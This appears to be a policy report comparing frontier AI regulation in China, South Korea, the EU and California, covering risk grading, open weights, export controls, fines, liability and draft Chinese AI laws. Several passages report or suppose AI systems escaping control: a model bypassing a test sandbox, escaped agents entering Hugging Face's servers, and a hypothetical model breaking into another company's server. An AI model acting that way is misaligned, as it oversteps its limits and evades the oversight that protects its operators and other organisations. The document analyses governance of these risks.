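Risk grading is the part of TC260's AI safety framework that has developed furthest. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, Version 2.0 sorted risks into five levels based on the setting in which a company uses AI, the system's intelligence and how widely people use it, and TC260 invited experts to help turn this grading into a national standard. On 15 July 2026, TC260 released a draft standard with five levels for AI applications, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". A developer or operator would grade each application by the probability and severity of harm, and the strictest result would decide the level. China Briefing (2026) expects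 regulators to attach heavier duties to the upper levels later, and state-owned companies to ask for the standard in tenders before any law does. Because the draft grades applications, a frontier model that a laboratory uses only for its own research would not fit easily.

Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In spring 2026 TC260 published a report that identified 11 threats to agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), they include a basic security framework, which will probably come first, and standards for testing agents, connecting them safely, managing groups of agents and grading their uses. The TC260 report deals mainly with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also proposes limits on an agent's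 autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control whatever its cause.

In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. This makes the agent standards more likely to address loss of control, but guidelines rank below administrative measures.

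The framework warns about weapons, but GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind the security assessment, has no category for them, and that assessment is the test that matters most in practice. Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the regulator's technical centres, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Another expert interviewed there described a planned combination of self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If TC260 writes that into a standard, China would move closer to the EU's outside evaluation.

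### Why Beijing supports open weights

China's top leadership has backed open-weight release. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that topped a well-known ranking for web programming. The next day President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In the same speech he said that AI should always remain under human control.

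Cheung and Wang attribute the policy to China's shortage of computing power. Outside developers improve a published model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run it offline on confidential data, and no foreign supplier can cut off their access. Countries that build on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. In this view, open weights strengthen national security, which helps explain why a government that controls so much else has placed few restrictions on them.

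Publishing model weights is not in itself a public service under China's Interim Measures, so it requires no filing. A developer that also runs a public chatbot on the model must file the chatbot, and so must anyone who downloads the weights and opens their own public chatbot in China. Running the model privately requires no filing.

Chinese scholars have proposed tighter rules on open release. At a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register open releases of ordinary technology, pass a security assessment and comply with export controls before releasing frontier technology, and in principle not publish technology central to national security. Huang Li, another scholar, wants to ban the publication of model weights that could help someone work out how to make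 biological or chemical weapons. By late July a commentary account of China's state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience, but Cheung and Wang found in August that legislation did not yet include it.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed revising the catalogue of technologies whose export the country bans or restricts. The revision would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

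China's proposal would control the deployment abroad of AI models that contain restricted technology. It would not cover foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. The commerce ministry took comments until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

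One stated aim is to keep AI from attacking critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A purpose-built hacking tool clearly belongs on the list, but the controls will be difficult to apply to general-purpose models because any strong programming model can write some malicious code and find some vulnerabilities. Officials could stop the release of most frontier models by reading the entries broadly, but the controls will hardly affect open weights if they read them narrowly.

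The first cases suggest a narrow reading of the controls. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 22 October, within a week of the proposal, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. AI Safety in China likewise concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

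Under the Interim Measures, the regulator reviews services within China and mostly ignores the release of weights, whereas under the controls the ministries would review transfers of weights abroad but not services. A Chinese company that offered a frontier model only to foreign customers, through a programming interface, would need neither review. A hacker in another country could therefore use a model that no Chinese authority had examined under either procedure, although the company could watch for abuse and close the account. The controls therefore protect China's technology and infrastructure better than they protect the rest of the world from misuse.

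### Staged releases

Some Chinese developers already delay or limit their releases. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to a September report by AI Safety in China, and the weights were public by 22 October, when EconoTimes wrote about them. In October, AI Safety in China reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking.

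A staged release lets the developer see how people misuse a model while there is still time to add safeguards or cancel publication of the weights. It also gives defenders time to find and fix the flaws that the model can find. Moonshot's delay of eleven days left very little time for either, and it may have had commercial reasons.

No Chinese law in force when these releases began required a developer to publish in stages. The filing procedure applies to services, and the export registration started only on 16 October. The companies may still have acted under pressure. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with several companies, including Z.ai. Such informal requests can work quickly in China, but they give other developers no published criteria to follow.

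### Who answers for a downloaded model

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act does not exempt open-weight models that meet the three Korean conditions. Its duties fit these models poorly, because the developer must monitor safety incidents throughout the life cycle but cannot see what happens on computers it does not own.

Suppose an American company publishes a covered model and a firm in Seoul fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses to help with hacking. Even if the fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the original compute, it could count as a substantial modification because it changes the model's risks. The firm would then take on every duty under Article 32, and the American company would remain responsible for the version it published. If the firm ran the model unchanged, the rule on modification would not apply.

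Under the Commission's guidelines, the same firm would normally not become a provider in the EU, because it used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The original developer remains responsible and has to consider such changes before it publishes the model. The AI Act exempts most open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but providers of models with systemic risk have the full set of duties even if their models are open-source. Under the code, evaluators should try as hard as a realistic attacker would, so a fair test of an open model has to include fine-tuning that removes its safeguards.

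The European approach is better for open weights because the original developer has the knowledge and money to test the model, and only it can decide not to publish the model. The Korean rule does cover a commercial firm that deliberately makes a model more dangerous, which the EU rule may miss. Neither rule is much use against an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy to a foreign website.

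California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights either. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases weights. The developer must also disclose its security practices, but only those for unreleased weights.

The size of a model does not settle which of these laws apply. If Kimi K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5 per cent, and Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives:

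C = 6 × (0.055 × 2.8 × 10^12) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

On these purely illustrative assumptions, the EU would presume that the model has systemic risk, while South Korea and California would not cover it. One of the world's strongest open-weight models could then be subject to frontier duties only in the EU.

### The argument over openness

The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that users can also bypass safeguards through fine-tuning or jailbreaks, and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a release is safe. In August, after Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, the model bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Moonshot could publish a better version but could not make users switch to it,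 whereas the developer of a closed model could have changed every copy in use.

Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can inspect an open model and defenders can adapt it to their needs. TC260 concedes part of this in version 3.0, where it criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards and outsiders can hardly check them. Safeguards that block discussion of malicious code can also hinder people responding to an attack. After OpenAI's escaped agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July, the platform's staff analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

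A senior engineer at Z.ai made a different argument to Cheung and Wang, that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. Most people do lack the computing power to serve a chatbot to millions of users, but a small group of attackers needs only one working copy. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $36 an hour. The need for hardware keeps out casual users but does not stop a criminal group or a state.

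Some benefits of openness are possible without immediate publication. A developer can give outside researchers and security teams early access, let them test the model with its safeguards removed, and publish the weights later if the results are acceptable. Defenders eventually need their own copy, as the Hugging Face case suggests, particularly when they work with confidential data. But a delay of some months harms them less than a mistaken release could harm everyone else. There is little reason to delay models behind the frontier when stronger ones are already public.

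## Supervision, penalties and liability

The largest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a developer that neglects its frontier safety duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to comply. The EU can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars for similar neglect. China's fines for AI services are also modest, but its regulator can keep a service off the market.

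### The Korean ministry and the AI Safety Institute

The Ministry of Science and ICT supervises the Korean law. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can carry out fact-finding inspections and issue suspension or corrective orders. The inspection power comes from Article 40, which lets officials demand documents from a company they suspect of a breach. ITIF wants the government to request only material strictly necessary for checking compliance and to keep it confidential. Confidentiality is a fair demand, but a narrow reading of "necessary" would hinder inspections of frontier models, because inspectors most need the internal test results and monitoring logs that companies most want to protect.

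The same ministry also promotes the AI industry. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the law's initial move towards an EU-style framework partly to the leading regulatory agency's institutional incentives. An agency may well want a broad law to strengthen its own standing, yet hesitate to enforce it against companies it is supposed to help.

Article 12 of the Act provides for an AI Safety Institute under the ministry. The institute analyses risks, develops evaluation standards and methods, and works with foreign partners. It cannot itself order corrections or impose fines. The ministry will probably depend on the institute's specialists to interpret what developers submit, so the institute could have more influence than its legal role suggests.

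ITIF proposes that the institute test models already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. These tests would give the ministry evidence that does not come from the developer, but only after the models have been released.

### Which breaches lead straight to a fine

Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won in three cases, which Chambers and Partners list:

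- a company fails to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI;
- a foreign company above certain size thresholds fails to appoint a domestic representative;
- a company fails to comply with a corrective order.

Any other breach of the safety and transparency duties can lead to a fine only under the third case. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists a corrective order as the sanction for missing labels on AI-generated content and for breaches of the high-impact duties. The same sanction applies to breaches of Article 32, which contains the frontier safety duties.

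| Breach | Ministry's first step | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice to users (Article 31) | Fine | At once |
| No domestic representative (Article 36) | Fine | At once |
| No label on AI-generated content (Article 31) | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
| Neglect of high-impact AI duties (Article 34) | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
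| Neglect of frontier safety duties (Article 32) | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |

A chatbot company that omits a required notice from its start screen is more exposed to penalties than a developer that has not assessed whether its model can help someone attack a power grid, because the developer can wait for an order and do the assessment then without paying a fine.

An order is a reasonable first response while the detailed rules are unfinished, because the ministry's aim is to get the assessment rather than collect a fine. But the ministry can only issue an order if it knows about the breach, and it relies largely on developers to report that their models are covered.

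### The grace period

The ministry's grace period for investigations and fines began when the law took effect and lasts at least a year, so it will end no earlier than 22 January 2027. Min reports in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", quoting its documents on the September 2025 draft.

Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry will still investigate exceptional cases, including deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. All of these require serious harm to have happened already. According to the article, the safety duty is meant to prevent major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable, but an investigation that starts after the damage cannot prevent it.

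In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period, as 김 (2026) reported in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*. It argued that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria remained unsettled. Small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready. The government had not announced a decision by 8 December.

The employers have a point about Article 32, since the ministry has still not finalised its safety notice, but a blanket extension would go too far. The ministry could resume investigations in January and impose no fines until the notice is final. The investigations would at least show the ministry which models are covered.

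### Foreign companies and the domestic representative

A foreign company must appoint a domestic representative if it reaches 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue or one million daily users in Korea. A company below all three thresholds must still appoint one if the ministry has fined it for ignoring a suspension or corrective order. According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits safety results under Article 32, asks the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact AI, and supports the company's measures for such products.

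The size tests suit consumer services better than frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and offer it to a few thousand Korean programmers without needing a local representative. The rule on past fines would apply only after the ministry had investigated the start-up remotely, sent it an order and fined it for not complying, all steps that a local representative would make easier.

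ITIF also objects to the size tests. It would examine foreign companies more strictly only when their systems count as high-impact, and would apply the same trigger to Korean companies. For frontier safety, the obvious trigger would be Article 32, so that every foreign developer of a covered model had someone in Korea accountable for it.

### China: control over the service

The Cyberspace Administration of China has its strongest power before a service launches, because a company cannot lawfully offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public if the regulator refuses its filing. Once a service is running, the Interim Measures on generative AI let officials inspect it and require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. For a breach, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction. If the company refuses to make the correction,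 or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service.

The Interim Measures leave fines to other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised that law's maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). That maximum applies only to breaches with "particularly serious" effects or consequences. For other serious breaches, the maximum is 2 million yuan, though the authorities can also close the website or app or revoke the company's licence. In the worst cases, the managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan personally. The law also allows lighter penalties, or none, for a company that quickly corrects a minor breach.

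These fines apply to prohibited content, weak network security and similar failures. The new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law has no penalty, and no fine applies specifically to a developer that releases a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

Suspension is a bigger threat than a fine. A company that earned $1 billion a year from its Chinese chatbot would lose about $2.7 million in revenue per day of suspension, almost twice the maximum fine. But neither suspension nor a refused filing affects a company that only uses its model internally.

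### What China has enforced

Chinese enforcement in 2026 has focused on content. In February the Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI-generated material. The penalties fell on people who posted misleading videos and stories, not on the companies that trained the models.

A 2025 Chinese campaign came closer to targeting developers. In its first phase, officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products over offences that included "undressing" people in photographs and offering services without the required registration. The regulator can therefore act against many products quickly, but no published Chinese case appears to involve a penalty for a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for a developer's loss of control over a model. The rules it enforces barely mention these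 dangers.

### China's safety institute network

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research organisation under the industry ministry. Much of its work is representing China in international discussions of AI safety.

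No law gives the association authority over companies, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or issue a fine. The Cyberspace Administration and the ministries already have the regulatory powers and have little reason to give them to a network of researchers. Several of the association's members still influence regulation by helping to write standards or test models.

South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis, but it too depends on a ministry to act on its findings. The EU's AI Office is unusual because it can both evaluate models itself and prepare the Commission's fines.

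### What Chinese courts add

Besides the penalties regulators impose for breaking rules, courts can award compensation for harm that the rules don't cover. On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI cases, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). The document's 24 articles apply existing law. As an "opinion", it guides lower courts but ranks below a formal judicial interpretation.

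Under Article 3, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. A victim must therefore usually show that the developer, provider or user acted intentionally or carelessly. In judging fault, a court considers:

- the setting in which someone used the AI, its autonomy and its transparency;
- the possible risks and how far they extend;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
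- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

The opinion contains no rule that the duty of care rises with a system's autonomy, although a court could reason that way. Greater autonomy could count against a developer that released a system able to act without supervision, and in favour of a user who could not predict what it would do. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang, in *规则转译* (2026), sees a higher duty of care for high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, but the claimant must still prove fault. Physical products that contain AI, such as self-driving cars, instead come under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective.

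Under the court's general principles, judges should also consider how general-purpose and specialised models, and open and closed ones, differ in how far their risks spread and how well anyone can control them. This passage is probably the most useful one for frontier models, because it lets a judge expect more from the maker of a powerful general model than from the maker of a translation tool.

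For chatbots that defame people or invade their privacy, the court adapted a rule from internet law. A provider is liable if it receives proper notice and does not promptly stop generating the harmful content. Si Yanli, an official in the court's research office, defended the rule by saying that providers cannot foresee every input or review every answer, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). However, the judges would not rule out liability without notice if a provider knew or should have known of an obvious infringement, according to *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an account of the drafting published on the court's website.

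The opinion mostly concerns disputes over faces, voices, privacy and copyright, but its fault rule could extend to more serious harm. Suppose a criminal uses a Chinese chatbot to write malware that shuts down a hospital, and the hospital sues the provider. No compulsory test covers this danger, so the provider may have complied with every regulation. The court could still ask whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether ordinary safeguards would have stopped it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding, could help a judge decide what a careful provider would have done.

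The hospital would also need evidence, most of which the provider holds. Sun explains that if a party refuses without good reason to produce electronic records it controls, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. This gives developers a reason to keep proper logs, but a developer that never recorded the relevant tests would have nothing to produce.

According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), another account on the court's website, a developer may avoid liability for code modules if it offers them free and open-source and publicly explains their functions and security risks. It is unclear whether model weights count as code modules. If they do, the exemption would encourage developers to disclose dangers, but a developer might also release a hazardous model, disclose its risks, and leave victims without compensation.

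The EU has chosen a stricter rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not fault. Neither approach is enough for catastrophic risk, because lawsuits come after the harm, sometimes years later, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

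### Fines in the EU and California

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for an intentional or negligent breach, or for refusing information or access to a model, without first issuing an order. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

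Under California's SB 53, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, make a false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers do not face it if they neglect their transparency or incident reports. New York will have the same $1 million limit for a first violation and a $3 million limit for later ones.

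### One company under four laws

Take an American developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion last year and a frontier model that every one of these laws covers. For the EU:

3% × $10 billion = $300 million

This is far above €15 million, so the maximum is $300 million. The other three laws set fixed amounts regardless of the company's size.

| Law | Maximum for one breach | Share of revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
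|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 0.014% | 74 minutes |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.0002% | About a minute |

The Chinese maximum applies only if the consequences are particularly serious, and the Korean one only if the company ignores an order or commits one of the two direct breaches. Penalties for separate violations can also add up. If the company broke ten separate commitments in its California framework, the limit would be $10 million, but it would take 300 violations to match the EU maximum for a single violation.

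Companies can also be fined under laws that are not specific to AI. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, which could reach $500 million for a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue if the authorities counted all of it. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, mainly over its handling of personal data. China has not yet introduced penalties of that size for frontier AI safety.

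### Is the Korean law too weak or too demanding?

Min calls the Korean law "largely an empty shell", citing the deferred fines, their low maximum, the high compute threshold and the narrow rule on domestic representatives. Min thinks meaningful oversight will have to come from the country's privacy law. The size of privacy fines supports this view. In August 2025 the privacy regulator fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 134.8 billion won over a data leak, roughly 4,500 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. But privacy law helps only when personal data is involved, so it offers little protection against a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

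ITIF makes the opposite complaint, that the Act burdens companies with "process-heavy reporting". It objects most to the self-assessments, documentation and risk reports for high-impact AI, and wants each sector's ministry to set measurable results instead. Companies seem to find the law hard to apply. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September. Of these, 212 were about transparency, and companies were also unsure how to tell whether their AI was high-impact.

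The two complaints are compatible, because paperwork can cost a company far more than the fine for skipping it. Employing two specialists at 100 million won a year each would cost almost seven times the maximum fine. A careless company can save that money by not complying, so the law can burden conscientious companies without changing the conduct that matters most.

For the frontier tier, Min's criticism is stronger than ITIF's. The burden ITIF describes falls mainly on companies with high-impact AI and those that label generated content. But Article 32 covers few models, if any, and their developers could easily afford the work. Even ITIF wants higher penalties for systemic or repeated breaches.

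Besides avoiding the fine, a large developer may comply because it wants government contracts in Korea or fears the publicity of an official order. The Act uses such incentives elsewhere, by having public agencies favour high-impact products whose makers have assessed their effects on fundamental rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the enforcement approach as "moderate", which is fair for a company that values its relationship with the ministry but overstates the pressure on a foreign developer with little business in Korea. Such a developer could ignore an order and treat 30 million won as a small operating cost.

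Basing fines on turnover, as the EU does, would correct the size of the penalty, and letting the ministry fine serious breaches of Article 32 directly would mean that a serious first breach no longer goes unfined. Neither change looks imminent. On 9 December, 박 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥* that the ministry's review group is leaning towards keeping regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum.

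## The scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law

Academics wrote all the proposed texts of a Chinese AI law. None has legal force, and neither the government nor the legislature has adopted one as its own draft. Without an official draft, these texts are the best available evidence of what Chinese legal scholars would require of frontier developers, and some of their authors work for institutions that advise the state.

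### Who wrote them

The oldest draft comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body. A team led by Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, released the first version of its "model law" as a reference for legislators. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)* dates the release to 16 August 2023.

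Such a role does not guarantee that scholars will shape the final law. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a collection of specialists' comments, Graham Webster recalls that a government office once asked a team of scholars to work on a personal data law. They finished a draft in 2005, but the project stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Other scholars' drafts, however, have contributed directly to official bills.

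Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the second group, whose draft appeared on 16 March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven drafters. Six work at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research organisation. The draft looks like a statute, with 96 articles and a blank for its starting date, but it has not been enacted, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, 2024).

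Two more universities published drafts in 2026. Scholars at Nanjing University, led by Chen Kun, published a short "basic law" on 9 April. Zhejiang University followed on 24 September with a draft of 99 articles, cut from 174 over about half a year. According to *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (陈, 2026), the Zhejiang team visited more than 20 AI and internet companies in Hangzhou, exchanged views with ministries, and worked on drafts of two local regulations at the same time. Its closest government contact may therefore be with the city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are headquartered.

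### The negative list

The CASS model law applies to AI the "negative list" used in China's foreign investment rules, which list the closed and restricted industries and leave the others open. Under Article 23, AI products and services on the list need a permit, while all others only need to be filed with the authorities. Article 24 requires the permit before research and development begins, as well as before anyone offers the product. This would be a large change for frontier laboratories, because China's current rules on generative AI apply only once a company serves the public.

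A new National AI Office would write the list and update it regularly. It would consider how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it, or illegally obtained or used it. These criteria closely follow the ones China's Data Security Law uses to classify data. They cover the theft or misuse of a model but do not mention harm from a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The office could still list such models on the grounds that they are important or easy to misuse.

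The model law contains no list and sets no compute threshold. The office would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the English translation, wrote for DigiChina that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what the list contained, and called the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high-risk. This is a serious weakness, because the same statute would allow one government to require permits for every large chatbot and another to leave frontier models off the list altogether.

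Article 43 applies to developers of foundation models whether or not they are on the list. In DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the article requires them to manage risks to national security, the public and individuals, and to stop serving customers who seriously break the law. They must also publish an annual social responsibility report and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. The draft doesn't define "foundation model", but Zhou takes the term to mean, in effect, a general-purpose model.

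### One model under the negative list

Suppose the first version of the model law were in force and the list included models able to carry out cyberattacks. A Chinese company wants to train a foundation model that will probably have this ability.

1. **Eligibility.** The company must be a legal entity established in China, and a Chinese citizen must be in charge. An American developer could apply only through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese head. The company also needs specialist staff for safety and human supervision, an ethics review system, an emergency plan and enough money and equipment for the work.
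2. **Application.** It submits evidence of all this along with a security assessment report. The report can hardly contain test results for a model that does not exist yet, so it would have to rely on the company's plans and earlier models.
3. **Decision.** If the office accepts the application on Monday 1 March 2027, it has until 15 March to check that the papers are complete and until 15 April to decide. It can extend the second deadline by ten days, to 25 April. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
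4. **Development.** The company keeps technical documentation, runs a quality management system and carries out safety evaluations. Its outside body supervises the work.
5. **Launch.** A permit states its scope, so a company with permission only to develop the model must apply again before offering it. It then displays the permit number on the product and makes sure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the model operates automatically.
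6. **Updates.** It must reapply whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks.

The last step could be the most burdensome for a frontier company. If it released four versions a year that each changed the risks, and each review took the full 45 days, it would have an application pending for 180 days of the year. The office could avoid this by issuing permits broad enough to cover later versions, but a broad permit would let the company add dangerous abilities without another review.

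If the model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's server, Article 34 requires the developer to act immediately and notify the companies that offer its model to others. These providers must contain the incident, tell users and report to the authorities. The draft sets no deadline in hours and leaves the details to other national rules. If the developer has not yet supplied the model to anyone, it is unclear who must report, because only providers have a duty to report to the authorities. The duty to allow human takeover also applies only to providers.

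After a major incident that involves a breach of the law, the office may suspend the permit and set a deadline for corrections. It may revoke the permit if the company misses the deadline or has another incident. Article 54 also lets the office summon a developer's managers and order a suspension when it finds a significant risk, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

A company that develops a listed model without a permit could be fined up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue. For a company with revenue of 6 billion yuan, this is 240 million yuan (about $34 million), or 24 times the current maximum under the Cybersecurity Law. But Article 63 sets no alternative fixed amount, so the maximum fine for a start-up that had no revenue last year is zero. The office could still order the start-up to stop, and other laws might apply.

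The penalty clauses in the first version also cite the wrong article numbers. Article 63 seems meant to penalise breaches of the permit duty in Article 24, but it cites Article 32, which concerns answers to questions from the public. The general penalty clause covers Articles 34 to 51, but the duties of developers and providers are in Articles 33 to 50. Read literally, the clause would exclude the duty to test a product's safety before release, which the drafters presumably meant to include.

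If the office left the model off the list, the company would file its service within ten working days after launch. For an ordinary chatbot, this looks more lenient than the current procedure, in which the regulator must accept the filing before launch. But Article 39 keeps any security assessment that other national rules require, so the present checks could continue alongside the new law.

### How the model law changed

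The CASS team released version 1.1 of its draft on 7 September 2023, three weeks after the original. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) reports that this version dealt with safety and with the division of duties and responsibility. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and version 3.0, credited to thirty people, in 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, still describes a "risk-calibrated" licensing system, so the permit idea survived the revisions.

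Later versions added protection for whistleblowers. Version 1.0 let anyone complain to the regulator about unlawful work on listed AI, but it did not bar employers from dismissing employees who did so. The protection matters more under a permit system than under most others, because the regulator bases its decisions largely on the company's own documents, and an employee may be the only person who can report that they are false.

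The revisions also widened ethics review. Article 40 of version 1.0 required companies only to follow the national rules on ethics review. A wider review would cover projects that never become public products, which is useful for overseeing frontier research. China issued its own ethics measures for AI in April 2026, so this part of the model law would now add less than it would have in 2023.

The most important change for frontier models is an exception for open source, which version 1.0 lacks. From version 2.0, a person who supplies a module of code free and open-source, and publicly explains its functions and safety risks, is not liable for it. People who provide free, open-source AI can also have their liability reduced or removed if they show that they have a proper compliance system and have taken safety measures. The rule on code modules closely resembles one that China's Supreme People's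 Court adopted in September 2026. The resemblance shows that the scholars' ideas can enter Chinese law without an AI statute, though it does not prove that the court copied them.

These conditions make the exemption much better than a blanket one, because a developer has to do some safety work to qualify. But they don't specify how much work is enough for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Some scholars would extend the relief to copyright. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes an updated academic proposal that would clarify when developers may use copyrighted works to train open-source foundation models.

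### Zhang Linghan's draft: critical AI

The 2024 draft led by Zhang Linghan uses a category called critical AI (Article 50) instead of a negative list. The category includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models whose training compute, number of parameters and extent of use pass certain levels. The draft leaves the levels to later rules and doesn't make clear whether a model must pass all three. If so, no model could qualify before its launch, because it would have no users.

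The authorities would identify critical AI and notify the provider, which would then have seven working days to register. Only a few other duties depend on official permission, since Article 49 requires a licence only where another law does. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to:

- set up a security management unit and name a person responsible for it (Article 52);
- assess the risks at least once a year, themselves or through a third party, and report to the authorities (Article 54);
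- monitor risks, tell users about them and give users a practical way to supervise the AI (Article 55);
- prepare an emergency plan, activate it immediately after an incident and report promptly (Article 56).

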